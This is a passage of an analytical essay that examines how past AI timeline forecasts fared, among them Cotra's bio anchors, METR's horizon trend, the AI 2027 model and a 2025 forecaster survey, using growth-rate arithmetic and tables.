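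But a correct hardware date doesn't confirm the brain estimate behind it. Kurzweil thought that simulating every synapse in detail would take $10^{19}$ calculations per second, a thousand times more than his figure for reproducing what each brain region does. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, using the higher figure delays the hardware date by 15 years. He also expected researchers to get the software by modelling the brain region by region. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes his 2029 date as an extrapolation to the point where people can emulate a brain. Current AI didn't come from brain emulation, so if AGI does arrive in 2029, his date will be right even though he expected a different route.

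He and Moravec deserve more credit for betting on computing power, since Shah and colleagues find that AI progress has largely followed it. They needed an estimate of the brain's speed only to turn that bet into a date.

### Why Cotra's date was late

It is too early to say that Cotra's median forecast of 2052 was wrong. People call it late partly because most current forecasts are earlier, but that is weak evidence. They also call it late because AI's inputs have grown much faster than she assumed, which anyone can check.

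In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compares Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with actual growth, using figures from John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because raw compute also happened to grow 3.6-fold and algorithms improved threefold. Their forecasts for spending and the price of compute were close, but they didn't account for longer training runs, and they expected algorithms to improve by only 30 percent a year instead of 200 percent.

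On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for

$$\frac{\log(3.0/1.3)}{\log(10.7/3.6)} \approx 77\%$$

of the shortfall in growth.

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which based its 16-month halving time on just six models. It compared the compute each needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. She also had evidence from software for a standard kind of optimisation problem, whose running time on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months over 21 years, and from an older survey of six fields, which Christiano thought was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

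She chose a slower rate than most of this evidence because large groups of researchers can directly optimise performance on a narrow problem with a clear benchmark. Nobody could do that for transformative AI, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Alexander argues that the evidence instead understated the rate, because reaching AlexNet's accuracy was an easy task by 2019, with few efficiency gains left to find, whereas frontier models still had much to gain. He says later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

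The table shows how each correction changes the date. It starts from $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020 and assumes a compute requirement of $10^{34}$ FLOP. This requirement is slightly above the median of Cotra's round numbers because her full distributions are centred higher.

| Assumption | Growth of effective compute per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's expectations | 3.6x | 2040 |
| Algorithms improve as fast as in the image-classifier study | 4.7x | 2036 |
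| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 8.3x | 2032 |
| Raw compute also grows as fast as it did | 10.7x | 2031 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for nearly eight of the nine years. More than three of those eight come from Cotra's decision to use a slower rate than her source gave, and the rest come from the source's estimate.

The first row gives 2040 rather than 2052 because it assumes constant growth. Cotra expected spending to rise more slowly after 2025, which reduces growth from 3.6-fold to about 2.4-fold a year from then on and moves the date to 2047. The remaining five years presumably come from the spread of her anchors and the 10 percent chance she gave to all of them being too low.

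Crox compares 12-fold actual growth with 2.5-fold expected growth, which makes the original error look worse. His figure for actual growth is higher because he estimates that raw compute grows at least fourfold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Both calculations use threefold algorithmic progress. His figure for expected growth is lower because he uses the default in the online version of Davidson's model, whereas Alexander's figure also covers Cotra, who expected spending to rise rapidly before 2025. Crox's numbers move the date for meeting the same requirement from 2048 to 2030, and Alexander's move it from 2040 to 2031, so the two differ mainly on how wrong the original date was.

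Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra's model used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. She spread the compute requirement over many orders of magnitude but treated the growth rate as nearly known. This is probably one reason her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

### What an error in the anchor costs

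The same arithmetic shows how much the brain estimate matters. To get from $10^{23}$ to $10^{34}$ FLOP takes

$$\frac{11}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 19.8 \text{ years} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{11}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 10.7 \text{ years}$$

If an anchor is wrong by three orders of magnitude, the forecast date shifts by 5.4 years at the slower growth rate and by 2.9 years at the faster one. At the faster rate, 10.7-fold per year, compute would reach even the evolution anchor of $10^{41}$ FLOP in 2037, three years before it would reach $10^{34}$ FLOP at the slower rate.

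That last result should make a forecaster suspicious, because reaching the evolution anchor by 2037 would require raw compute to grow about five-billion-fold from its 2020 level. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis that found fourfold annual growth technically feasible until 2030 if developers were prepared to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The analysis didn't show that this rate could continue through the 2030s. The last column below therefore assumes that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and 2.4-fold a year afterwards.

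| Compute requirement | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year | 10.7x until 2030, then 2.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{31}$ FLOP | 2034 | 2028 | 2028 |
| $10^{34}$ FLOP | 2040 | 2031 | 2032 |
| $10^{37}$ FLOP | 2045 | 2034 | 2040 |

If growth slows, raising the requirement from $10^{34}$ to $10^{37}$ delays the date by almost eight years, longer than under the old growth rate. The anchor matters little only if AI reaches the requirement before growth slows.

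Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with the right growth rates, but Crox's update also changed the compute requirement. Davidson had used $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, in line with Cotra's anchors. Crox guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, applied Davidson's estimate of the increase in effective compute needed for full automation, and got $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP.

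| What Crox changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2040 |
| Growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

His headline date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, which give dates from 2026 to 2035 and also differ in how much growth slows. With the growth rates corrected but the brain-based requirement unchanged, the model gives late 2034, close to *GATE*'s 2034. Replacing the requirement moves the date another six years earlier. The constant-growth formula would move it only about three and a half years, probably because Davidson's model limits how much of the world's computing can go into training.

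Correcting the growth rates accounts for only half of the change from a brain-based forecast to one for 2030. The other half depends on the 2.5 percent figure, which Crox admits is hard to support with data. Crox's requirement also relies partly on biology, because Davidson estimated the gap between partial and full automation partly from how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

Alexander thinks Cotra's anchors fit well with how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to be from its goal. The second part is subjective, since nobody knows the distance left. He rules out her shortest anchor because METR finds that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. He doubts that AI will need a horizon of years, because companies can split most projects into shorter pieces. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training sample, while METR's is the length of a task.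 A model could learn long tasks from short samples, so success on METR's tests doesn't show which of her anchors was right.

### METR's doubling time after 2025

Trend-based forecasts are newer, but some have already gone wrong by similar amounts. METR's seven-month doubling time from 2025 is the clearest case.

A forecaster who extrapolated the seven-month doubling trend from January 2025 would have expected 1.7 doublings over the next year. METR later estimated one doubling every 131 days since 2023 and one every 89 days since 2024. Those rates would have produced 2.8 and 4.1 doublings in that year, so the forecast would have fallen 8 to 17 months behind.

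This error can be compared with Cotra's by measuring both as growth rates on a logarithmic scale. The horizon grew 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast as the seven-month trend implied, and effective compute grew 1.85 times as fast as Cotra and Davidson expected. Extrapolating a measured trend did not obviously protect against underestimating growth, but it made the error easier to notice, because METR could see the change within about a year by testing new models.

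In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but the horizon figures reported for the models of late 2026 don't yet show one.

### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes in detail how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its main milestone was a "superhuman coder", which is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder.

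The timelines model behind it soon turned out to be too fast by its authors' own standards. With median settings, the version closest to their later model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicted one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year change:

| Reason for the change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help with research before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
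| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | About 1 year |

Mistakes in the model contributed the most. It included an implicit assumption that software improvements don't get harder to find, and a bug made early AI systems too helpful to researchers. Only about 0.6 years came from measured horizons, which had grown more slowly at 80 percent success than expected. Errors in how a model uses trend data can therefore put a forecast off by years, even when the data are good.

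The model gave Lifland a median of December 2028, but he used 2030 to allow for errors he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 was closer, although this too compares it with a newer forecast rather than an outcome.

### Grading the scenario

The AI 2027 scenario made predictions that people can check sooner than its forecast of a superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised that estimate to between 70 and 90 percent.

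The two results aren't directly comparable, because the August grading dropped the older predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025. The score also depends on the method of averaging. In the first grading, the average over categories was about 65 percent, but the average over individual predictions was 75 percent and their median was 84 percent. Nearly half of those predictions concerned compute, so counting each prediction equally gives compute much more weight than the graders thought it deserved.

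If progress continued at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it would arrive in early 2028. Both dates imply that it arrives in the scenario about 20 months after publication, near the end of 2026. The full range of 70 to 90 percent gives dates between early and autumn 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland's improved model gave much later dates, 2029 or beyond, in December 2025, so the two forecasters may have corrected too far. Kokotajlo gives this method little weight, though, and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it.

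The misses so far have mostly concerned people and institutions. The authors say their biggest error was in forecasting public concern about AI, since the survey they chose to measure it hardly changed. They predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects and prioritize acquiring compute by mid-2026, and they think they would have heard if that had happened. They also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was more like zero to two months.

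The authors graded their own work and revised some of the starting values as they did so. They now believe AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had thought, which lowers the score for that measure even if the speedup has grown since. More importantly, the grading covers only the part of the scenario in which trends continue. The part in which AI takes over its own development hasn't begun, and the model's earlier mistakes were in that part.

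The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, another trend-based forecast, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight of the essay's major predictions. It rates three as on track and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are unresolved or too early to grade.

### How 421 forecasters did on 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends to the public, asked people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions with the results. The last column shows the predicted rise as a share of the actual rise, both measured from the scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

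| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Share of the rise predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. That is a good record for one year, and it doesn't show a general tendency to underestimate benchmark scores. Some of the misses had specific causes. For example, several people expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench because a strong result might bring more scrutiny of their models.

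The AI Digest recruited most of these forecasters through its newsletter and social media, so they weren't a typical expert panel. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. According to Epoch AI, a separate study found that superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work. The survey's respondents made a similar mistake, giving only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

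The forecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting value in the survey. But many of them also assumed two- to threefold growth, when revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting value of $6.4 billion, their assumption would have given at most $19.2 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2 percent when about 0.6 percent did.

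The respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so the benchmark results did little to show which group had the better timeline. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores show about progress toward replacing human workers.
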